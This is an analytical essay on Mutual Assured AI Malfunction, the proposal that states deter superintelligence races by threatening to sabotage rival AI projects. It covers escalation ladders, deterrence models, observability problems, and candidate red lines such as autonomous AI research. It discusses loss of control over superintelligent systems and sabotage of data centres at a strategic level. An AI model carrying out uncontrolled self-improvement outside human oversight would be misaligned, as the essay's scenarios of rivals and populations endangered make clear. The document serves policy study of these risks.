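# Identifying and Attributing a Destabilising AI Project, and the Conditions for Deterrence by Threatened Sabotage

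## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which the threat of sabotage keeps states from trying to dominate one another through artificial intelligence (AI). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about how soon anyone could.

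The proposal grew out of the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Washington start a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI before anyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this would backfire, because China would react as such a project neared its goal. They also doubted that a voluntary moratorium would work, because without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They propose MAIM as an alternative to both, along with measures to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to strengthen a state's own economy and military.

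### The argument step by step

The case that Hendrycks and colleagues make for MAIM has five steps.

1. If one state alone possesses superintelligence, it threatens the survival of the others. It could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them, perhaps including the means to find an adversary's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles.
2. If that state loses control of the system, it threatens the survival of the others too, since the damage would not stop at its borders.
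3. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and they will try to disable it before it is complete.
4. They have the means to do so. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners would need years and enormous sums to protect them.
5. A state that understands all this expects its bid for dominance to fail, and holds back. The other states reason in the same way, and the result is a standoff that postpones superintelligence.

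Much of the argument's force comes from combining two dangers, dominance and loss of control. A rival government has reason to fear a superintelligence whether or not anyone can control it. Even friendly governments have to worry about a developer losing control, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper. They also explain that the danger might arrive quickly because, in an "intelligence recursion", AI systems would design their own successors without human researchers, and a lead of a few months could grow into an overwhelming one.

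Researchers disagree about how overwhelming the advantage from superintelligence would be. The policy researcher Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country's safety depends on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival rather than on a fixed threshold. If China could always follow closely behind the United States, through its own research or by stealing models, it would have little reason to attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view and adds that unfounded fears of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. The argument therefore depends at least as much on what governments believe about superintelligence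 as on what it could really do. Delaney notes that scepticism about whether today's language models can lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so the two governments may hold different beliefs.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, so that each side can tell how far the other has gone and what might follow. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs.

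Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. Intelligence services find out what a rival's developers are building without damaging anything. The next rung is covert sabotage, which slows or degrades a project while leaving its owner unsure whether an enemy or an ordinary fault is to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a precedent. The third rung is an overt cyberattack, in which the attacker disrupts the project openly and accepts the diplomatic consequences. The fourth is a physical attack on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary, though they expect some leaders to contemplate it. The top rung is wider hostilities, including large-scale strikes on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

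They want each side's readiness to climb the escalation ladder to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that gradual escalation also gives the threatened state several chances to back down, and lets the state making the threat try mild measures before harsher ones when it is unsure whether the mild ones will work.

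The proposal assumes that the less escalatory forms of sabotage stay usable. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter someone is to discourage an act by making it less attractive. The state that makes the threat is the deterrer, and the state it hopes to influence is the target state. Abecassis gives the example of the United States trying to deter China from invading Taiwan by threatening military intervention and severe economic consequences. The red line, which is the act or condition that is supposed to trigger the response, is a large-scale attack. The United States deliberately leaves its exact response unclear, and the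 red line is implicit, but the threat may still influence China.

Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail. For example, a country might supply an ally with weapons so that an invader would expect to be beaten. Deterrence by punishment threatens the target with losses meant to outweigh its gains even if the act succeeds, such as economic sanctions after a conquest.

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, since sabotage is supposed to stop the project and keep the state behind it from benefiting from it. At the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens things unrelated to AI, MAIM relies on punishment instead. Strategists often regard denial as less escalatory than punishment, provided that the deterrer can make the act fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project, and he expects the deterrer to fall back on punishment. His essay lists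 seven conditions for successful deterrence.

The last term, assurance, is the promise that a state which complies will not be attacked. Every deterrent threat implies this promise. Parking fines, for example, would give drivers no reason to look for a legal space if wardens fined every car in the street. Under MAIM, a state that gives up its bid for superintelligence must likewise be able to expect its rivals to leave its ordinary data centres alone.

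### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he chose the name largely for the allusion and that the two cases differ in many ways.

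MAIM differs from MAD mainly in when the deterrer acts. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike a rival's AI project before the project is finished, and so before it has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this description and liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

No victim could overlook a nuclear strike, but states trying to deter an unfinished AI project have to act on signs of what it might become. A state that relies on retaliation can also wait for its enemy to start the war, while a state that carries out a MAIM threat has to attack first, and its target may have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States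 risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it could plainly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who fault MAIM for lacking the features of MAD. They argue that MAD has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions, and that MAIM has the more limited aim of holding off a dangerous project for some years, until states can move to verifiable arrangements. In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues do apply one lesson from the nuclear case. The superpowers limited their own missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues would like similar understandings against fortifying AI data centres. Nuclear deterrence would stay in place, with the vulnerability of AI projects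 added to it.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a descriptive claim, that the great powers are already in this position with each other, and a normative one, that they should make the arrangement more stable. Delaney complains that some responses confuse the two.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", but elsewhere calls it a dynamic that may soon exist. Hendrycks was more cautious in the podcast, telling Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar. Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet see states making threats or carrying out sabotage to stop AI progress. The claim is easier to defend as a forecast that governments will begin to make such threats once they take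 superintelligence seriously.

Delaney put numbers on a forecast of this kind, with China as the deterrer and the United States as the target. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he thinks it is 60% likely to take action that sets American AI back by at least six months. If China acts, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement and are mainly useful for locating disagreements. For example, someone who thinks China would be far too afraid of retaliation to strike can accept the 70% and still reach a total close to zero.

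Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear strategy. They ask governments to make the escalation ladder clear, build large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips out of the hands of rogue regimes and accept some form of inspection. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with an agreed division of the benefits.

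Iskander Rehman and two co-authors have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the danger of premature or mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their answer depends on the forecast that states will sabotage each other's projects anyway. If so, rules that make their behaviour more predictable are an improvement, but if states would otherwise have left those projects alone, encouraging them to prepare attacks adds a new danger.

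A person can also accept the forecast and still want the opposite policy. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers an American lead to a MAIM standoff should favour hardening data centres and promising severe retaliation. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without the extra time, and how one values a future shared with China.

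### The debate and the questions it raises

When the paper appeared, Dan Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI; Eric Schmidt had earlier run Google. Adam Khoja, who wrote the later reply with Hendrycks, works at the same centre. Several early critics worked at research institutes but did not write on their behalf. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* in April 2025, the same month as Abecassis's essay. Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, wrote his commentary with Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. RAND also published a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, that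 states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his centre funds it.

Arnold's objection concerns what states can know, which involves three separate questions. The first is whether a project is dangerous. The deterrer has to decide this before it acts, even though data centres also run everyday consumer services. The second is whose project it is. In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, so threatening Washington helps only if Washington can restrain the company concerned. The third is who sabotaged the project. The target state faces this question after the sabotage, once it has worked out that the failure was an attack.

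Evidence that settles one of these may be useless for the others. A foreign government can spot a large data centre in a satellite photograph, and may find its owner in public records, but it can't learn from either what the machines inside are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur, because the prospect of losing a project is discouraging whoever causes the loss. But deterrence is harder to achieve without judging whether a project is dangerous, because a state that expects its rivals to attack harmless projects too gains no safety by holding back.

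## Why a deterrent threat depends on observation

A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if the rival expects to be sabotaged if it races to superintelligence and left alone if it does not. Both expectations depend on how well the deterrer can see what the rival is doing, and on how well the rival thinks the deterrer can see it.

### The seven conditions

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis turns earlier research on deterrence into a checklist. He draws in particular on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM. Deterrence succeeds when:

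1. The target state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

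Monitoring is one of the listed conditions, but most of the others also depend on what the deterrer can observe. To sabotage a project, a state has to know which data centres or machines it relies on. The state's will to act depends on how sure it is that the project is dangerous, because a government has good reason to hesitate before attacking a nuclear power over a project that may be harmless, and the target can count on that hesitation. The threatened punishment deters only in proportion to the chance of incurring it, so a state that expects to escape notice can disregard even a terrible one. Clear communication also depends on observation, because if outsiders cannot observe the behaviour that a red line describes, the target has to guess what its rival will treat as a violation.

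Whether a target responds to costs and benefits depends on what the deterrer can observe as well as on the target's own leadership. If the deterrer cannot tell restraint from racing, the target faces the same threat either way, and even the most calculating leaders have no reason to hold back because of it.

Two of the conditions also conflict. A state could hardly reach superintelligence without crossing a red line at fully automated AI research, but Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which anyone could react. The same AI systems that write ordinary software could soon afterwards be writing a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal, so a deterrer would have to watch more closely and respond faster than seems practical. An earlier line would give more warning but would also cover much harmless work.

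Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make monitoring easier by giving states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the red line but can extract them only with a threat that already works. He considers having the state threaten something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He notes that this is apparently unprecedented, that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that nobody could take the resulting transparency at face value.

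### Threats and assurances

The checklist has no separate item for assurance. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of how states use the power to hurt one another, the economist Thomas Schelling treated assurance as part of the threat. His example is a gunman's warning not to take another step, which works only if the gunman will hold his fire when the person stops.

For AI, assurance depends on knowledge as well as the good faith that governments usually focus on. Even if China sincerely promised to spare harmless American projects, that promise would be only as reliable as its ability to recognise them.

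### A simple model of the target's choice

A small model makes the argument exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature on MAIM. A state is deciding whether to race to superintelligence, and it considers six quantities:

- G, the value of success;
- K, the cost of racing;
- L, the loss it suffers if a rival sabotages it;
- d, the chance that sabotage stops the project;
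- h, the chance of sabotage if it races;
- f, the chance of sabotage if it holds back.

If the state races, sabotage stops the project with probability hd, so the project succeeds with probability 1 − hd. The state pays K in any case and suffers L with probability h. Racing is therefore worth (1 − hd)G − K − hL on average. If the state holds back, it wins no prize and pays nothing for a race, but its rival may still attack it by mistake, so holding back is worth −fL. The state prefers to hold back when

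(h − f)L + K > (1 − hd)G.

The left side is the extra cost of racing, which is the project's cost plus the additional sabotage it attracts, and the right side is the expected prize. The table below uses G = 100, K = 10, L = 40 and d = 0.8.

| Chance of sabotage if the state races (h) | Chance of sabotage if it holds back (f) | Extra cost of racing | Expected prize | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
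| 0.9 | 0.05 | 44 | 28 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 18 | 60 | Race |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 28 | Race |

A well-informed rival, which detects nine races in ten and rarely attacks by mistake, deters the state from racing. A poorly informed rival, which misses half the races and often attacks a state that is holding back, does not. Neither does a rival that attacks nine times in ten whatever the state does, because holding back would not protect the state from sabotage, and racing at least gives it a 28% chance of the prize.

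With these numbers, the threat works only if h is greater than 0.75 + f/3. Even a deterrer that never attacked by mistake would have to sabotage more than three in four races, so the poorly informed rival would fail even without its false alarms. Because h depends on both noticing a race and deciding to act, a deterrer that noticed 90% of races would have to act on more than five in six of those it noticed. Mistaken attacks raise the threshold, so a deterrer with an f of 0.3 would have to sabotage more than 85% of all races.

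False alarms weaken the threat of punishment, because a state can suffer L even when it holds back, but they do not weaken denial. If sabotage always worked and a racing state nearly always faced it, racing would waste K, so the state would not race however many harmless data centres its rival also attacked. In the example, an indiscriminate attacker could deter in this way only if the product of h and d were above 0.9. A defender of MAIM who is confident in sabotage can therefore worry less about assurance than someone who, like Abecassis, expects sabotage only to delay a project.

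Deterrence also depends on the size of the prize, G. Even the well-informed rival fails to deter once G exceeds about 157, and some governments may value lasting dominance far more highly than that, relative to what they could lose through sabotage. A state that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first would also count the disaster it avoids as part of G. In the model, however, the state cares only about average outcomes. Abecassis notes that leaders are often averse to risk and might refuse a gamble that looks good on average, though he adds that fear or ambition could make them take risks they would normally avoid.

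The state can also race in secret. Delaney remarks that if the United States expected Chinese sabotage, it might do best not to race "visibly". Suppose that hiding the project doubles its cost to 20 but lowers the chance of sabotage from 0.9 to 0.5. Against the well-informed rival, holding back is then worth −2, racing in the open −18 and racing in secret +20, so the threat leads the state to hide the project instead of giving it up.

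### Preventing a project and deterring it

An attacker can prevent a project by stopping it whatever its owner wants, but deters it only by leading the owner to decide against it. The indiscriminate attacker in the table prevents 72% of races but deters none.

Prevention and deterrence also differ in practice. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides continued their research more slowly. He warns that the sample is limited, but sabotage never halted AI development in the exercises he had seen. Each side prevented some of the other's progress without persuading it to give anything up. Stuxnet likewise damaged an enrichment programme that Iran had already decided to run.

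A state that relies on prevention has to keep attacking for as long as its rival keeps trying, and any of those attacks could start a wider conflict. Successful deterrence requires no attacks, but it requires more of the intelligence services. For prevention, the deterrer only needs to know what its rival is doing, while for deterrence the rival must also believe that the deterrer knows and that it can recognise restraint. Suppose a government has a spy inside a foreign AI company. The spy can guide sabotage, but he has no influence on the company's plans while nobody suspects he is there, and a government that reveals how much it knows may lose him.

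Outsiders will also find deterrence harder to confirm than an act of sabotage, which can leave evidence such as a ruined data centre. A state that never starts a project may have feared sabotage, or it may have lacked the money or doubted that superintelligence was possible.

### Hidden arms programmes and preventive war

Political scientists have studied a similar problem, in which one state may be secretly building weapons and another must decide whether to attack before they are ready. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments. A government chooses whether to make these investments, so a threat can influence that choice. Earlier theories instead considered shifts caused by economic growth, and held that a large and rapid one was enough to cause a preventive war.

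In one model, a target decides whether to pay for an arms programme, and a deterrer decides whether to attack before the programme succeeds. If the deterrer can observe the target's decision perfectly, there is peace. The target knows that a programme large enough to matter would provoke an attack, so it does not start one.

Debs and Monteiro (2013) set out in their *Online Appendix* when the problem arises. The target's gain from arming is δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)], where w_T(1) is what it could expect from a war if it had armed, w_T(0) is what it could expect if it had not, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. If this gain is no larger than the cost of the programme, k, arming is not worthwhile and there is nothing to deter. The deterrer compares the gain with what a preventive war would destroy. If the whole stake is worth 1 and the deterrer could expect w_D(0) from that war, the war would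 destroy 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0). If the gain from arming is smaller than that, the deterrer is better off accepting the new weapons.

When a target wants to arm and a deterrer is willing to fight, the outcome depends heavily on intelligence. The target benefits from arming only if it stays hidden, so it has to multiply the gain by its chance of escaping detection. For illustration, suppose arming is worth 30 and costs 6. If the deterrer attacks every programme it finds, arming is worthwhile only if the target has more than a one-in-five chance of going undetected.

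When its chances are better than that, the target may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The deterrer knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Neither side can always make the same choice. If the target never armed, the deterrer would have no reason to attack and the target could then arm safely, whereas if it always armed, the deterrer would always attack and arming would be pointless. So targets sometimes arm, deterrers sometimes attack on suspicion, and some of the states they attack have not armed. In the earlier example, this means f rises above zero even though nobody has misread any evidence.

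### Waiting until a programme is nearly finished

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds the passage of time. One state, B, works towards nuclear weapons in two stages, while another, A, watches and decides in each period whether to attack. In each period, B completes the first stage with probability ε or, if it is already in the second stage, completes that with probability λ. A learns B's stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing. If A discovers that B has reached the second stage, it attacks at once.

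A tolerates the programme in the meantime, since war is damaging and B may still be years from success. But the longer A goes without news, the more it suspects that B has reached the second stage. Bas and Coe derive a formula for this suspicion in their appendix. For example, if B has a 20% chance per period of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, then after one period of silence A should think it 18% likely that B has reached the second stage. This rises to 43% after three periods and 59% after five. At some point A may judge the risk too high and attack without confirmation. Bas and Coe call the war mistaken if B turns out to have still been in the first stage.

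A attacks sooner and makes more mistakes if B's weapons would shift the balance of power further, or if war becomes less damaging. The same is generally true when B's programme can advance much faster. Better monitoring reduces mistakes, because A is more willing to wait for news when it expects some to arrive.

However, better monitoring does not always stop more programmes. It makes A more likely to catch B in the second stage, but also more likely to learn that B is still in the first, which reassures A and gives B more time. When A has poor intelligence and is impatient, better monitoring can therefore make proliferation more likely and war less likely. In other circumstances, it generally has the opposite effects.

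The historical evidence fits the idea that attackers wait until a programme nears success. Bas and Coe examined 219 cases, which Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarises. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases where intelligence estimates put a programme less than four years from success, compared with 1.9% where success seemed further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the near cases. These percentages imply at most a dozen or so attacks, which is a small sample. Bas and Coe also had only American intelligence estimates, and had to assume that other potential attackers had roughly the same information. Even a programme close to success usually escaped attack, so the figures don't support treating attacks as automatic.

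### Why the two models disagree about transparency

Debs and Monteiro find that perfect transparency brings peace, while Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. The two results are compatible because the observing state watches for different things in each model. In Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns*, it watches for the decision to arm and punishes it. In Bas and Coe's model, state A watches state B, which may try to arm. When the two have made no deal, A reacts only to how far B has got, not to the fact that B is investing, so A is practising prevention rather than deterrence. B therefore always invests, because trying has no downside and might succeed before A notices.

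MAIM could easily turn out the same way. Its proponents want ordinary AI development to continue and would reserve sabotage for projects that become dangerous, so a state could keep improving its systems, as B does, and hope to finish before anyone reacts. To get the better result, rivals would have to agree that starting a certain kind of work is itself a violation, and be able to see when someone has started it.

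A deal could attach a penalty to the investment itself. Bas and Coe study such deals in separate work and conclude that states are most likely to reach one when a nuclear programme is either rudimentary or seemingly close to success. A late deal has to offer the proliferating state more, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict and an early deal only by the weaker threat of sanctions. A state that foresees the better offer will reject the early one and continue its programme. If governments bargained over AI in the same way, a country might speed up its research to get a better offer for stopping.

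The paper *Peaceful Uncertainty* offers a more hopeful result about commitment problems. These arise when a state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength later, which gives its rival a reason to fight now. Most models assume that both sides know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but fewer than the older models predict. Governments that judge by the present gap in their AI capabilities may feel little urge to attack, but they would also be slow to foresee a sudden leap from an intelligence recursion.

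### Where AI departs from the nuclear models

Many of the models' assumptions may not hold for AI. In Bas and Coe's model, after B acquires nuclear weapons, A makes larger concessions and the two live in peace. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a state that lost the race to superintelligence would have nothing left to bargain with. If a government shared this fear, the model implies that it would attack earlier and on weaker evidence.

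The harm expected from war has the opposite effect. War would be more harmful because the United States and China both already have nuclear weapons, whereas a typical proliferator has none, and this makes A wait longer to attack. Covert sabotage would harm the attacker much less than war would, but a state whose AI project suffers a cyberattack can repair the damage and resume. An attack in the Bas–Coe model, by contrast, settles the dispute. The model's conclusions about when a state will attack therefore do not apply directly to a contest in which it can carry out limited attacks repeatedly.

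Both models also have one state arming and the other watching, but in the AI race each of the main rivals does both. Arnold describes in AI Frontiers how a government that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project may strike first, and how the rival, foreseeing this, has a reason to move even earlier. Fear of attack can then lead both sides to act even if neither has seen the other cross a red line.

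The successful development of a superintelligence is also harder to detect than that of a nuclear bomb. Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when B acquires a bomb, so A can be somewhat reassured while B has not revealed one. A developer would not have to test a superintelligence openly and could keep it secret while using it, so rivals would learn little from the absence of an announcement.

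A government may also have much less time to act against an AI project than against a nuclear programme. Bas and Coe count a nuclear programme as near success when intelligence puts it within four years of a weapon. Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to last months, and Abecassis notes that others think it could happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it. A government that waited until an AI project looked nearly finished, as attackers in the nuclear cases tended to, might have no time left to act.

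Finally, outsiders can identify the stages of a nuclear programme. In their data, Bas and Coe could place several countries in the first stage because those countries had not finished building a suitable reactor, their only route to the material for a bomb. AI developers do not have to build anything so distinctive. They make their systems more capable in many ways at once, and a model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research.

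## What makes an AI project destabilising

A state that threatens to sabotage destabilising AI projects has to decide which projects are destabilising, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no single criterion. They describe the danger variously as a bid for dominance, a large lead in capability and an intelligence recursion. They also write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That may predict how governments would behave well enough, but it is useless as a rule because a state that wanted to comply would have to guess what its rivals believe.

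A workable red line has to cover dangerous projects and exclude harmless ones, and both governments have to be able to tell which side of it a project is on. The line could be based on a project's activities, its systems' capabilities, the resources it uses or its backers' intentions.

### Activity: an intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and his co-authors' most frequent example of a destabilising project is an intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified once a rival state had a huge number of AIs building the next generation on their own.

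A project counts as destabilising when its AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and build the next model without people. Taken literally, this definition includes some harmless work, such as a weak model that repeatedly retrains itself on a university computer, or a large project whose AI systems soon stop improving.

The definition also leaves out some dangerous work. A developer could comply by having one employee approve each training run while AI systems did everything else. A company whose researchers remained in charge could also pull far ahead if AI made them much faster. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, made a similar criticism of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. It thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

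### Capability: what the finished system can do

An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted in Abecassis's essay for MIRI, lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as "critical capabilities". Under a capability definition, a project is destabilising when its model has any of these capabilities, however the developer built it.

This would make some existing systems violations. Hendrycks and his co-authors reported in 2025 that some AI systems without safeguards against bioweapons already outperformed experts on numerous virology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A government that accepted those scores as proof of expert virology would have had grounds for sabotage on the day the proposal appeared. Virological skill is also a strange reason for one great power to attack another, because its main danger is that terrorists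 might use it, and the same paper deals with terrorists separately.

A list of capabilities can also be too short. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that a superintelligence could invent some weapons nobody has yet thought of, so nobody could test for them. Testing may also come too late, because a developer can test a model only once it exists, and by then a rival may have lost the chance to stop the project.

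### Resources: chips and computing power

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI chips to enriched uranium to argue for export controls. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power developers use for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. The comparison also suggests a red line. A state might declare that it will not tolerate one owner holding more than a certain number of chips, or a training run above a certain size.

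A threshold based only on computing power would include data centres that only serve consumers or run scientific simulations, and would leave out a project that needs fewer chips because it has better methods. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats the overall capability of AI as the product of the computing power used in training (C) and a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms (m). A limit on C alone therefore permits more capable systems as m rises. If algorithms became four times as efficient, developers could stay within the limit and build a system that would previously have needed four times as many chips.

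### Intent: a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe what would provoke sabotage as an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". A government makes such a bid when it decides to use AI to put other states at its mercy. It might sometimes announce this aim. By their description, the Manhattan Project for AI that the congressional commission proposed in 2024 would have had strategic monopoly as its stated goal.

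Most governments would not be so frank, and a rival could misjudge even an honest one. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and strengthen their economies with AI, and a rival could easily mistake a state that followed this advice for one seeking dominance. They also say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way, and these would all count as destabilising if that aim were enough.

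Intent is also irrelevant to half of the argument for MAIM, because a developer with no wish to dominate anyone could still lose control of its system. A government's intentions may change once it has the power to act on them, so even perfect knowledge of its present plans would only partly reassure its rivals.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four imaginary projects.

| Project | Activity | Capability | Resources | Intent |
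|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial coding model that also speeds up AI research | Not crossed while people direct the research | Perhaps crossed, depending on the test | Crossed if training took enough chips | Not crossed |
| A national cloud programme that stockpiles chips | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed | Unclear |
| A small laboratory with a better algorithm | Crossed only if it fully automates its research | Crossed if the model is strong enough | Not crossed | Probably not crossed |
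| A declared safety project that automates research | Crossed | Probably crossed | Depends on its size | Not crossed |

In a real case similar to that of the coding model, Anthropic in 2026 released Claude Fable 5 for general use and kept Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group. According to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, the two are identical except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts in a few sensitive fields and gives worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A commercial product and a tool for AI research can therefore be the same model with different restrictions, which the developer can lift for its own staff. A rival that tested only the public version would underestimate what the developer could do with the model.

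The cloud programme may only host office software and hospital records. But its chips could also run thousands of copies of an AI that does research as soon as the government built or stole one, so the stockpile shortens the time between a decision to race and a recursion. A rival has some reason to worry, but sabotaging the programme would mean attacking civilian services over something nobody has done yet.

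A limit on chips would at first do little to hold back the small laboratory. If its algorithm is ten times as efficient as everyone else's, the laboratory can match a competitor that has ten times as many chips. It would still need many chips to run a large fleet of AI researchers, so the limit might hold it back at that stage, unless a company that already owned the chips had acquired the algorithm by then.

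The safety project is the hardest of the four to judge because it might reduce the risk of losing control, one of the dangers MAIM is supposed to prevent. Rivals could fully believe its declaration and still object that a system able to automate safety research can probably automate other AI research too. OpenAI, for example, intends its planned AI researcher to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Exempting safety work would also give every developer a reason to claim the exemption.

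A deterrer could combine definitions, treating a large concentration of chips as a reason to investigate and autonomous research as a reason to act. It would then leave the cloud programme alone, provided it could find out what the chips were being used for. It would still miss the small laboratory and classify the safety project as destabilising.

### How close AI research is to full automation

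Figures from 2026 are relevant to where the recursion line would fall in practice. In September, Anthropic published an index that rates its research and development work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use with no human involved. At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

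Hendrycks once gave "thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic therefore already has enough agents to meet that description, and it remains short of the red line only because its AI research is not fully automated.

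OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were at the time producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked.

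OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives estimates for March to October. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

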